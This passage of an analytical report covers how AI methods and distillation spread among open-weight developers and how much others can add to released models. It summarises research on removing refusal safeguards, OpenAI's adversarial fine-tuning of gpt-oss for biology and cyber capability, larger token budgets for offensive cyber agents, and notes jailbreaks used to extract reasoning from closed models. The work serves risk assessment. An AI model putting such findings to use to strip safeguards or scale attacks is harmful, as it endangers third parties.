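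The method that went the other way, Muon, speeds up training. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced it outside Moonshot in *Muon*. It is an optimizer, the software that calculates how to change a model's weights after each batch of text. The standard optimizer, AdamW, treats each weight largely by itself, while Muon treats a whole matrix of weights as one object. A proposed change to a matrix consists of independent directions with different strengths, and often a few are much stronger than the rest. If the strengths are 10, 1 and 0.1, Muon sets all three to about 1, so the model also learns from the weaker directions. Mathematically, it replaces the proposed change M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths, with UVᵀ.

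Jordan and colleagues had compared optimizers on a model with 124 million parameters. Moonshot's researchers wanted to know whether Muon would work on much larger ones. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, found that its advantage shrank as models grew, partly because some weights became too large. They changed the update to:

W_new = W_old − η (0.2 · O · √max(A, B) + λ W_old)

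O is the evened-out change, A and B are the dimensions of the matrix, and η sets the size of the step. The term λW_old shrinks the weights slightly at every step to keep them from growing too large. The square root corrects for the matrix's shape. In a matrix of 4,096 by 1,024, for example, the typical entry of O is 1/64, and multiplying by √4,096 = 64 brings it back to 1. The factor 0.2 scales the steps to the usual size of AdamW's, so a team can switch to Muon and keep most of its settings. With these changes, Muon reached a comparable result with about 52 per cent of AdamW's computing. Moonshot published the code in February 2025, and PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, now offers Moonshot's variant alongside the original.

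In a test with a 53-billion-parameter model, combining Muon with MLA pushed some of the scores that attention uses to rank tokens above 1,000, which can make training collapse. The usual remedy normalises the numbers behind those scores, but it doesn't work with MLA, because MLA never fully reconstructs some of them when the model is in use. Moonshot invented a substitute called QK-Clip. If a head's highest score reaches 400 and the limit is 100, QK-Clip halves both sets of weights that produce the score, which brings it back to 100. Moonshot then trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in error.

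DeepSeek adopted Muon in its next generation of models. *DeepSeek-V4* (June 2026) follows Moonshot's shrinking and scaling steps but evens out the strengths more precisely, with eight fast rounds of calculation and two slower ones. DeepSeek left out QK-Clip because, about two years after introducing MLA, it had replaced it with newer attention designs that allow normalisation. Each company therefore improved what it took from the other.

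### Copying still takes work

Z.ai combined methods from both companies, and its GLM-5 report of February 2026 describes the problems this caused. With Muon, MLA averaged 51.6 over four tests, compared with 54.8 for grouped-query attention. Applying Muon to each attention head separately raised MLA's average to 53.4, and changing the size of the heads raised it to 53.8. The report describes this as matching grouped-query attention, although the average was still about a point lower. Z.ai also had to change the number of heads. DeepSeek had chosen its number to suit a particular NVIDIA processor, and Z.ai considered it inappropriate for other hardware.

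In September 2026, DeepSeek also began applying Muon head by head. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) cites other work when explaining the change, so it's unclear whether the idea came from Z.ai.

GLM-5 also adopted DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), which DeepSeek introduced in September 2025. Ordinary attention reads every earlier token in full. With DSA, a small, low-compute component called an indexer first scores all the earlier tokens, and the main attention then reads only the 2,048 highest-scoring ones, or 1.6 per cent of a 128,000-token text. Z.ai reports that this halves the cost of handling texts of that length.

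Z.ai adopted the method quickly and with little training. It trained the indexer briefly, then adapted the whole model with 20 billion tokens, about a fiftieth of the 943.7 billion that DeepSeek had used. The sparse version did better than its predecessor on two long-text tests, equally well on one and worse on another. A developer can evidently train much less if another has already shown that a method works and published how to train it.

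Other companies were slower. The table below combines dates from the technical reports with a list of sparse-attention models from *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (Ding, 2026).

| Method | First public use | Later user | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLA | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | Moonshot, February 2025 | 9 months |
| Muon for large models | Moonshot, February 2025 | Z.ai (GLM-4.5), July 2025 | 5 months |
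| Muon for large models | Moonshot, February 2025 | DeepSeek-V4, June 2026 | 16 months |
| Sparse attention | DeepSeek, September 2025 | Z.ai, February 2026 | 5 months |
| Sparse attention | DeepSeek, September 2025 | Alibaba and Tencent, August 2026 | 11 months |
| Sparse attention | DeepSeek, September 2025 | Moonshot, October 2026 | 13 months |

Several of the later users built their own variants, such as Alibaba's, which selects tokens in blocks of four. By November 2026, *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), a model for images and text, combined DeepSeek's sparse attention with a training schedule from Alibaba that switches from full to sparse attention only late in training.

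There doesn't seem to be a good measure of how long methods take to spread across laboratories, and this table doesn't provide one. It shows when companies released models, not when they started working on a method, and it leaves out methods that nobody copied. Closed companies may have adopted some of these ideas within weeks without announcing it.

When developers all copy the same method, they may also copy its weaknesses. Ding suspects that this has happened with sparse attention, because open-weight models began to fall further behind closed ones at about the time their developers adopted it (see "How far does the open ecosystem trail the closed frontier?"). Ding supports this suspicion with a proof about a two-step task, in which a model must combine information from the entire input to compute an address and then look up the entry at that address. A model with full attention can always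 do this in two layers. Ding proved that a sparse model with too few layers does hardly better than guessing, even if information from every token could in principle reach its output.

The proof doesn't cover the models in the table. Ding also shows that a sparse model can do the task perfectly whenever k^(L−1) is greater than N, where L is the number of layers, k is the number of tokens each layer reads, and N is the number of entries in the task's table. With k = 2,048, three layers are enough for about four million entries, and GLM-5 has 80 layers. Ding calls the main message conceptual rather than quantitative. Coinciding dates are weak evidence too, especially since the closed companies rarely disclose what kind of attention they use. Z.ai errs in the other direction by calling DSA "lossless by construction", since its own tests show small losses.

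### Following a result without the recipe

DeepSeek and Moonshot published their methods. Developers can also replicate a result when the inventor reveals little more than that it's possible.

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, and OpenAI did not publish how it had trained o1 to do so. Several developers produced their own reasoning models within months. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after o1, with weights that anyone could download. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train and that o1 took ten times as many, though the figure for o1 is a "speculative guesstimate". Ho heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced the approach in about two weeks. The true delays were probably longer than the gaps between release dates, since OpenAI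 must have finished o1 some time before announcing it.

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, provides a rarer kind of evidence because an academic team rebuilt it before DeepMind published the details. The team knew the general outline of the design but not the exact architecture or training procedure. Its program, RoseTTAFold, came out seven months after AlphaFold 2 became known, on the same day as DeepMind's paper. It scored about 80 on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90, and probably used about half as much computing. That is close, but the ten-point gap matters a lot for applications that need the higher accuracy.

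After the first success in both cases, everyone else knew that the effort would pay off. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, which more runners managed once one had done it. A follower can also skip some of the inventor's dead ends. In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast with Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect, Nathan Lambert says he suspects that Chinese developers get more from each dollar than their American rivals. He cites a Moonshot engineer's explanation that it helps to be catching up rather than pushing the frontier.

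Even so, replication takes experimentation and time. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so they can't simply be copying known methods. A company that learned every detail of a rival's model on the day of its release would still have to train its own, which Ho assumes takes three months. Meanwhile, the rival would continue to advance. These delays explain why a developer can stay close to the leaders for years through replication without ever catching up.

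### Training on a stronger model's outputs

Distillation lets a developer train its own model, the student, on the answers of a stronger model, the teacher, even if the teacher's maker publishes nothing about how it works. The developer writes many questions, collects the teacher's answers, and discards the bad ones. It then trains the student to produce the remaining answers, token by token.

In distillation's original sense, a student model is trained on the probabilities a teacher model assigns to every possible next token, so it also learns which alternatives to the chosen token were nearly as likely. Someone who uses a closed model through its interface normally gets only the text. For reasoning models, the intermediate steps are the most valuable part, and the companies behind closed models try to hide them. According to Lambert, Chinese developers use jailbreaks to extract those steps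 from Claude and GPT.

The best public example is DeepSeek's distillation of R1, an open-weight model, into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of some 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. An outsider could probably have done much the same through an interface, because training on text requires only written examples, although Epoch AI classes this case as distillation with access to the teacher model's probabilities. The scores below, from Epoch AI, are percentages on three tests: AIME, a difficult mathematics competition; MATH, a broader collection of competition problems; and GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

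| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

R1 and the largest student have almost the same number of active parameters (those used for each token), but R1 has 671 billion parameters in total. At 4 bits each, R1's parameters take up about 336 gigabytes, which requires five processors with 80 gigabytes each. The 32-billion-parameter student needs 16 gigabytes and fits on a good consumer graphics card. Distillation therefore made most of R1's mathematical skill available to people who could not have run R1 themselves. In terms of ecosystem capability, it lowered the *k* that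 an actor needs.

How much of its teacher's performance a student keeps depends heavily on the test. The smallest student retained 86 per cent of its teacher's score on MATH but only 36 per cent on AIME, and its 33.8 on GPQA isn't far above the 25 expected from random guessing. An assessor who had only the MATH scores would greatly overestimate this student.

Estimates of how much computing distillation saves developers vary widely. On GPQA, the Qwen students reached a given score with several times less initial training than other models would need. On MATH, the saving was a factor of hundreds or more. Such a large difference suggests that individual benchmarks are a poor guide, so Ho also looked for models that kept their quality across many tests. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its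 training, so it accounts for at most a six-fold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models, which it distils from larger ones, seem to be several times smaller than the originals, and people who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time.

Ho infers from this, with little confidence, that distillation can reduce the overall computing power needed for training several-fold. If the factor is four, a developer with a tenth of its rival's computing power could train as if it had two-fifths, which is a large improvement but not parity. The evidence is thin, and it mixes savings in training data (Olmo 3) with savings in parameters (the mini models).

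Distillation has limits besides the student model's size. Developers may tune distilled models to particular benchmarks, and OpenAI's mini models often do worse at recalling facts. A company can also keep its best model to itself or sell it only to selected customers, so outsiders can't collect its answers. And a student model can't learn to act reliably as an agent from examples alone. It also has to attempt tasks itself and learn from the results, so its developer still needs practice environments and the computing power for reinforcement learning.

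Lambert thinks this last limit is making distillation less important. A few years ago, a developer could get close to the frontier by training on a million of a stronger model's worked solutions. Now such examples mainly give a model a start in a new area, and most of the improvement comes from later reinforcement learning. The strongest model also isn't always the best teacher. Lambert points out that researchers built the best open collection of reasoning examples with QwQ-32B, an old and fairly small model, and that many attempts to improve on it with stronger teachers have failed for reasons nobody understands.

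According to Lambert, the technology analyst Ben Thompson holds the opposite view, that reinforcement learning makes distillation more valuable because a developer can use a rival's best model to grade its own model's attempts. Lambert objects that a large training run involves perhaps 20 to 40 million attempts, so grading them through an interface would be extremely slow and expensive.

The cost may be less of an obstacle than Lambert thinks. If each of 30 million attempts contains 20,000 tokens and grading costs an assumed $5 per million tokens, the total is $3 million, which a company that trains trillion-parameter models could afford. But expensive processors would sit idle until the grades arrived, and the developer would struggle to hide tens of millions of suspiciously similar requests from a rival. It could avoid both problems by running a weaker grader itself, and Lambert doubts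 that the stronger one would give better results.

### The dispute over distillation

Early in 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax alone allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Ho takes from Lambert, that would be 100 billion tokens, or 25 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. Ho agrees with Lambert that this much data could meaningfully improve a model.

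*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory in September 2026. It accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. In a joint report that November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. The committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from those models. They also wrote that American companies are helping to supply the data used to train Chinese models.

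*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. They are right that it is standard. OpenAI distils its own large models into small ones, and DeepSeek trained V4 by first making separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and programming and then distilling them into one model. The dispute is about using a competitor's model without permission. This isn't in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competing ones. In the same report, an unnamed US official described distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

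A company such as Anthropic is well placed to detect the collection, since it can see which accounts send which requests. It can't see what happens to the answers afterwards, so it can't tell from its records how much they improved anyone's model. It also competes with the companies it accuses. Independent evidence is weak. Some researchers compare the words and phrases that different models overuse, and their results could mean that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. There are similar suspicions about Anthropic's models and DeepSeek's outputs. Models can also pick up a rival's habits from AI-written text on the web, even if nobody collected it for that purpose.

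In their podcast, Lambert and Brand argue against the idea that distillation explains most of the progress. Anyone can run the best open-weight models and train on their outputs, without fake accounts or jailbreaks. If outputs were enough, many developers would have caught up with Z.ai and Moonshot by now, and they haven't. Lambert opposes restrictions on distillation, so he has a stake in the answer too, but the argument is good. It shows that a developer also needs things like a strong base model and skill in reinforcement learning. It leaves open how much outputs help a company that already has those things.

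The two podcasters mention other possible reasons for the Chinese companies' progress: more processors, including some that evade American export controls, more purchases of training data, and small teams that concentrate on one model. Nobody has separated the effects. An experiment could do this by training the same base model twice, once with examples from the latest Claude and once with examples from an older open-weight model. Brand doubts that a Chinese developer would publish such an experiment, because it would have to admit how it got the Claude examples. Until someone does, the evidence better supports calling such examples one factor among several than the main reason.

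### Do open developers act as one large laboratory?

Much passes between open-weight developers. If they worked as a single laboratory, an assessor could add up their staff and processors and forecast what the total could build. Researchers in a real laboratory share methods, models, data, failures and hardware, so the comparison can be tested by checking whether the developers share each of these too.

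Open developers share methods, usually within about a year, as they did with MLA, Muon and sparse attention. They also share models. Skywork, a Singaporean company, stopped training its own base models and now builds on other people's. One of its reasoning models starts from the 32-billion-parameter student in the table above, so it contains work by Alibaba, DeepSeek and Skywork. Another starts from a Chinese research group's vision model, which uses Qwen for language. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond DeepSeek* that many Chinese developers at first built on Llama, from the American company Meta. Similarly, the French developer Mistral used the mixture-of-experts design before DeepSeek released an especially effective version, which Moonshot then adapted.

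Developers sometimes even publish their failures. For GLM-5, Z.ai tested several kinds of attention that need less computation. One simple scheme, which limits half the layers to nearby text, lowered the score on a 128,000-token test by 30 points. Other teams can read that result and skip the experiment. But publishing is voluntary and selective, and most training data stays private.

Developers don't pool their processors, apart from joint projects such as NVIDIA's coalition. Ten developers with 10,000 processors each can therefore train ten medium-sized models at once, but not one model that needs 100,000. They also repeat one another's work, since each has to run its own experiments and train its own base model. Adding up their processors would therefore overstate the largest model they could build, perhaps by a wide margin.

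Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful open models, and their strategies are quite different. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai concentrate on one flagship each, while Alibaba offers models of many sizes to attract customers to its cloud. Their designs differ too. DeepSeek-V4 combines two kinds of compressed attention, whereas Moonshot's *Kimi K3*, released a little later, uses one that Moonshot developed itself. Some of this variety is useful, because ten teams trying different ideas may find a good one that a single laboratory would have rejected. Moonshot later combined its own design with DeepSeek's sparse attention in Kimi K3.1 Pro.

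Rivalry limits what developers tell one another. MiniMax and Z.ai are publicly traded, which Brand thinks puts them under pressure to release impressive models. Interconnects mentions accusations that Huawei presented reworked Qwen models as its own, which would make no sense within a single laboratory.

Developers can also leave the open ecosystem. Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024, though in July 2026 it announced that its next large one would be open. In 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open-source AI "the path forward", but by April 2026 the company seemed to be preparing a closed model and promising open versions "eventually". Baidu, StepFun and MiniMax moved from closed to open after the success of R1. MiniMax has since made its licences more restrictive. The House committees cite reports that the Chinese government has considered limiting foreign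 access to the country's most advanced models. A developer that stops releasing weights may also stop publishing its methods.

Ideas and researchers move between open and closed developers, so it makes little sense to treat the two groups as separate laboratories. Closed companies read the same papers as open developers and can download the same code. Open developers also adopt ideas from closed companies. For example, DeepSeek-V4 uses an attention sink, which lets an attention head ignore all earlier tokens when none is relevant, and DeepSeek credits OpenAI among its sources for the technique. The exchange probably favours closed companies, since they can use everything open developers publish while keeping much of their own work secret.

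An assessor forecasting the next open-weight models can therefore assume that a published method will reach most serious developers within a year or so, and that others will imitate a closed company's breakthrough even sooner if it is valuable enough. But processors, private data and experienced staff need separate estimates for each developer. In February 2026, for instance, it would have been reasonable to expect more efficient long-text processing from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot soon, but not to assume that Z.ai had Moonshot's training data.

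## How much can others add to a model after its release?

Few organisations can train a competitive base model, but many can improve one that someone else has published. People can train it further, merge it with related models, connect it to tools and documents, put a better harness around it, let it work for longer, or use it together with other models.

Some of these changes make a model willing to use abilities it already has, while others let it solve problems it couldn't solve before. A developer who tests only the published version, with its refusals in place and a plain harness, can miss both kinds of gain.

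### Abilities that refusals hide

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much refusals hide in two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, at sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Their "safety gap" is the difference in dangerous capability between a model as published and the same model without its safeguards. They knew of no test that pairs realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, and publishing one could itself be a security risk. They therefore used a substitute:

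effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of harmless multiple-choice questions on subjects relevant to weapons and hacking that the model answers correctly. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests, from a separate set, that the model answers.

The Llama models' accuracy on biology rose from about 55 per cent at 1 billion parameters to about 85 per cent at 405 billion. The published versions, with one exception, complied with fewer than 5 per cent of the harmful requests, while versions without safeguards complied with up to 95 per cent. At 95 per cent compliance, the product of accuracy and compliance would rise from 0.52 for the smallest model to 0.81 for the largest. For nearly all the published versions, it stayed below 0.05. The gap between the published versions and those without safeguards widens with size because larger models know more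 and refusal training hides the extra knowledge. Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern. A developer who tested only the published versions would see almost no difference between a small model and a model hundreds of times larger.

The trend is more informative than the absolute values. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that knew nothing would get about 25 per cent right by guessing, and at 95 per cent compliance it would score 0.24. Dombrowski and colleagues also warn that the measure is too high if models answer dangerous questions less accurately than harmless ones. Removing safeguards by fine-tuning also lowered the models' accuracy on trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though larger models lost less. A method that edits the weights without training did little damage.

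All of these models had ordinary refusal training. Researchers have also tried to build safeguards that resist removal. Evaluators test these with adversarial fine-tuning, which is extra training meant to estimate the most harm someone could get from released weights. According to Casper and colleagues, the best safeguards have withstood only several hundred steps of it when other teams tested them. Even if a model resists thousands of steps, an attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to remove its safeguards.

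### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers removed the model's refusals and also tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* simulates an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker can't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch but can train it much further. The researchers trained the larger gpt-oss model with OpenAI's own best methods. After a first round of training, the model refused almost nothing and did about as well as before on general tests.

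For biology, they trained the model on specialist problems and on using a web browser. Four internal tests covered the stages at which a would-be attacker is likely to get stuck. For one, scientists with doctorates wrote questions about laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that nobody could find online. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more. The researchers compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

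| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
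| SecureBio's tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with browsing |

Scores changed most on the long-answer questions about biological threats. The published gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version did better than human experts, who scored about 20 per cent. The fine-tuned version still scored below the experts on finding errors in protocols, even though the researchers had created training data for that skill.

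For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. The fine-tuned model did slightly better on these than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and o3 did better than both. No model succeeded in any of five simulated computer networks without hints.

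The researchers explain the different outcomes by what fine-tuning could change in each field. In biology, most of the gain came from removing refusals and adding the browser. In the cybersecurity tests, the published model had never refused, and browsing turned up useful information only 4 per cent of the time. The model failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively in skills of that kind. None of the other methods the researchers tried added more than four percentage points.

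OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biology capabilities of open-weight models but wouldn't advance them significantly. It had judged o3 to be below the "High" capability level of its safety framework, so a model mostly weaker than o3 seemed acceptable. The results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

The researchers list several reasons why a real attacker might do better. Their training data were limited and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple harnesses and didn't combine gpt-oss with other models. Further training on general text might restore biological knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original data. Most of the tests were harmless substitutes for the real tasks, and some had margins of error of several points. The researchers also warn that the small effects of successive releases could add up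 to a dangerous level (see "How should release decisions and rules take the ecosystem into account?").

Another limitation has the opposite effect. The researchers didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so the baseline was too low and gpt-oss seemed to add more than it did. OpenAI's conclusion that the marginal risk is small is therefore fairly reliable on this comparison. Its estimate of gpt-oss's absolute capabilities is less reliable, because better harnesses or data would raise it. The results below with larger budgets also suggest that the small gain in cybersecurity doesn't carry over to later models.

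### Merging models

Merging combines the weights of several models without any further training. In the simplest method, task arithmetic, someone starts with a base model and several fine-tuned versions of it, calculates how each version differs from the base, and adds the differences together:

W_merged = W₀ + λ · Σ (Wᵢ − W₀)

W₀ is the base model's weights, each Wᵢ is the weights of a fine-tuned version, and λ is a number that scales the total change. If one version is good at mathematics and another at medicine, the merged model might be good at both, or it might be worse at both because the two sets of changes can pull the same weight in opposite directions.

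Earlier tests of merging mostly used specialist models with clearly separate tasks, but people on Hugging Face fine-tune models for many overlapping or conflicting purposes. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested merging under these conditions. The study took four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and twelve public fine-tuned versions of each, merged random groups of two to twelve versions, and evaluated the merged models on 16 standard tests. Of six merging methods, only task arithmetic reliably produced a model better than both the base and the individual versions, and the average improvement was generally below 1 per cent. The newer methods, several of which are designed to resolve conflicts between the versions, usually produced models close to the base model.

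So an assessor has little reason to expect much from merging arbitrary models. But an average over 16 tests can hide a large gain on one of them. When Hitit and colleagues merged all twelve versions of the smallest Llama model, a method that was unreliable overall raised the model's score on one test by 13 per cent. They also tested only small models. The few merges that seem most relevant to a specific dangerous task would still be worth trying.

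### Tools, documents and harnesses

A tool can make up for a skill that a model lacks, as when a model that makes arithmetic mistakes uses a calculator. Retrieval software can make up for missing knowledge by finding relevant documents and adding them to the model's input. This weakens one of the more promising safeguards for open-weight models, filtering dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with almost no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when its input included a text with the answer. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a model could find the right text by itself. Human experts search their own fields better than non-experts do, so the missing knowledge may still be an obstacle.

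Estimates of what a better agent harness adds range from nothing to almost a doubling of the score.

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, had strong models write harnesses for weaker ones. The tasks were harmless puzzles about what the characters in a story know, believe or want. Each strong model could try out its harness on 5 per cent of the questions, and the researchers then tested the finished harness on all of them. The best harness raised the average accuracy of GPT-5.4-mini, a small closed model, from 0.49 to 0.91 without changing its weights. Most of the gain came from moving unreliable reasoning steps into ordinary code, sorting questions by type and enforcing the required answer format. On one of the four tests, the harnesses could produce the answers using fixed rules, so the high score there reflects little reasoning by the model.

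In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-5 in Codex, their makers' own coding harnesses. Neither model seemed to do better there than in METR's default harnesses, one of which is very simple.

The two results are compatible. METR replaced one general-purpose harness with another, whereas the harnesses in *AI4AI at Test-Time* were suited to one narrow set of tasks and were added where there had been almost no harness before. A harness probably adds most when the model is weak, the task has a regular structure and the starting point is poor. Qian and colleagues did find that the stronger of their two target models, Gemini-3.5-flash, gained less. If this holds for open-weight models too, harnesses are another way to transfer ability from closed models to open ones.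 Someone could pay once to have a strong closed model write a harness, then use that harness with a downloaded model as often as they liked.

Developers can also train a model to do by itself what it previously did only with a harness. The gains from training and from a harness overlap only in part, because such training doesn't always make the harness redundant. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes experiments in which models trained this way performed worse than models of the same size that used the harness. Larger models, longer written reasoning and simpler harnesses narrowed or closed the gap. The paper also proves, under a standard assumption about computational complexity, that a model that reasons only briefly can't reproduce a harness that carries out a certain kind of search.

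### Larger budgets at run time

The simplest way to get more from a model is to let it work for longer. Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens a model can use on a task, which keeps tests affordable and comparable, but an attacker doesn't have to keep to that limit.

In 2026 the AI safety group Lyptus Research tested models on 291 offensive cybersecurity tasks, and ten professionals helped establish how long the tasks take humans. Lyptus reported the results as time horizons, where a model with a three-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human expert three hours. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Giving the same model five times as many tokens thus made its horizon 3.4 times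 as long. Lyptus found that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and at that rate, the same gain would take about ten months of progress.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a similar effect. AISI and the security company Irregular gave models up to 50 million tokens or 1,000 turns per attempt. The models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size took about twice as many extra tokens as the last. Even so, an attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60, so $500 would pay for around 50 average attempts.

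Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. AISI writes that many models used to soon stop improving because they lost track of what they were doing or couldn't recover from mistakes. It dates the change to about November 2025. This fits OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss a few months earlier. Letting several copies of that model vote on an answer did not improve its biology scores, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional cybersecurity challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts in private, for instance on a copy of open-source software, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

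Using more tokens also improves performance on longer tasks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested models on attacking simulated networks, including a corporate one that took 32 steps to compromise. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off, and required no particular technical skill from the operator. The best attempt completed 22 of the 32 steps.

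Even actors with fairly few resources can afford some of these gains. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) examined how much an attacker could improve an agent using eight hours on one H100, a powerful NVIDIA processor, which costs $16 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The agent improved significantly, especially where a failed attempt left no lasting change in the system it was attacking.

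These results come from cybersecurity, where an agent can often tell whether an attempt has worked. AISI cautions that they may not hold in other fields, or even for all software engineering. The Lyptus result also comes from a closed model, and an open-weight model that loses track more easily would gain less. Still, a cybersecurity score is hard to interpret without its token budget. AISI capped the budget at 2.5 million tokens in some tests and used a simple harness, and it acknowledged that both choices understated what the models could do. It kept the cap because without it the newest models succeeded so often that their time horizons could not be calculated.

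### Several models together

Research has shown that people can misuse several models together even when each one appears safe when tested alone. Combining models can also raise performance when they have different strengths. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different*, a blog post about security testing, took the better result of two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4 Pro and GLM 5.1, in each of ten scenarios. Together they matched Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7. But the pair used twice as many tokens per scenario, and a second attempt by either model alone might have produced some of the same gain.

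### Putting the gains on one scale

It's hard to compare a 10-point gain in mathematics with a 13 per cent gain on another test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose that a model trained with an amount of computing C scores 40 on a test, and that an improvement made after training raises this to 60. If an unimproved model would need an amount C′ to score 60, then:

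compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the improvement raised that score as much as training with five times the computing power would have. The researchers ran no experiments of their own and could often give only a minimum for the gain. In one case, a small model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much computing power to train, so the gain was more than 20.

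Some of their estimates:

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Running cost, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use several tools | More than 20 | 0.1% | Same |
| Reasoning step by step | More than 9 | None | 10 times |
| Agent harness, on programming | More than 10 | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions, on mathematics | More than 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
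| Learning from a stronger model's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | Same |

Most of the improvements had a gain above 5, and the extra training typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original. Davidson and colleagues put the computing for GPT-4's training at around $50 million. One per cent of that is $500,000, and 0.01 per cent, which was enough for some improvements, is $5,000. (Which actors can make such changes is a question for "How is a threat model built for capabilities that no single developer holds?")

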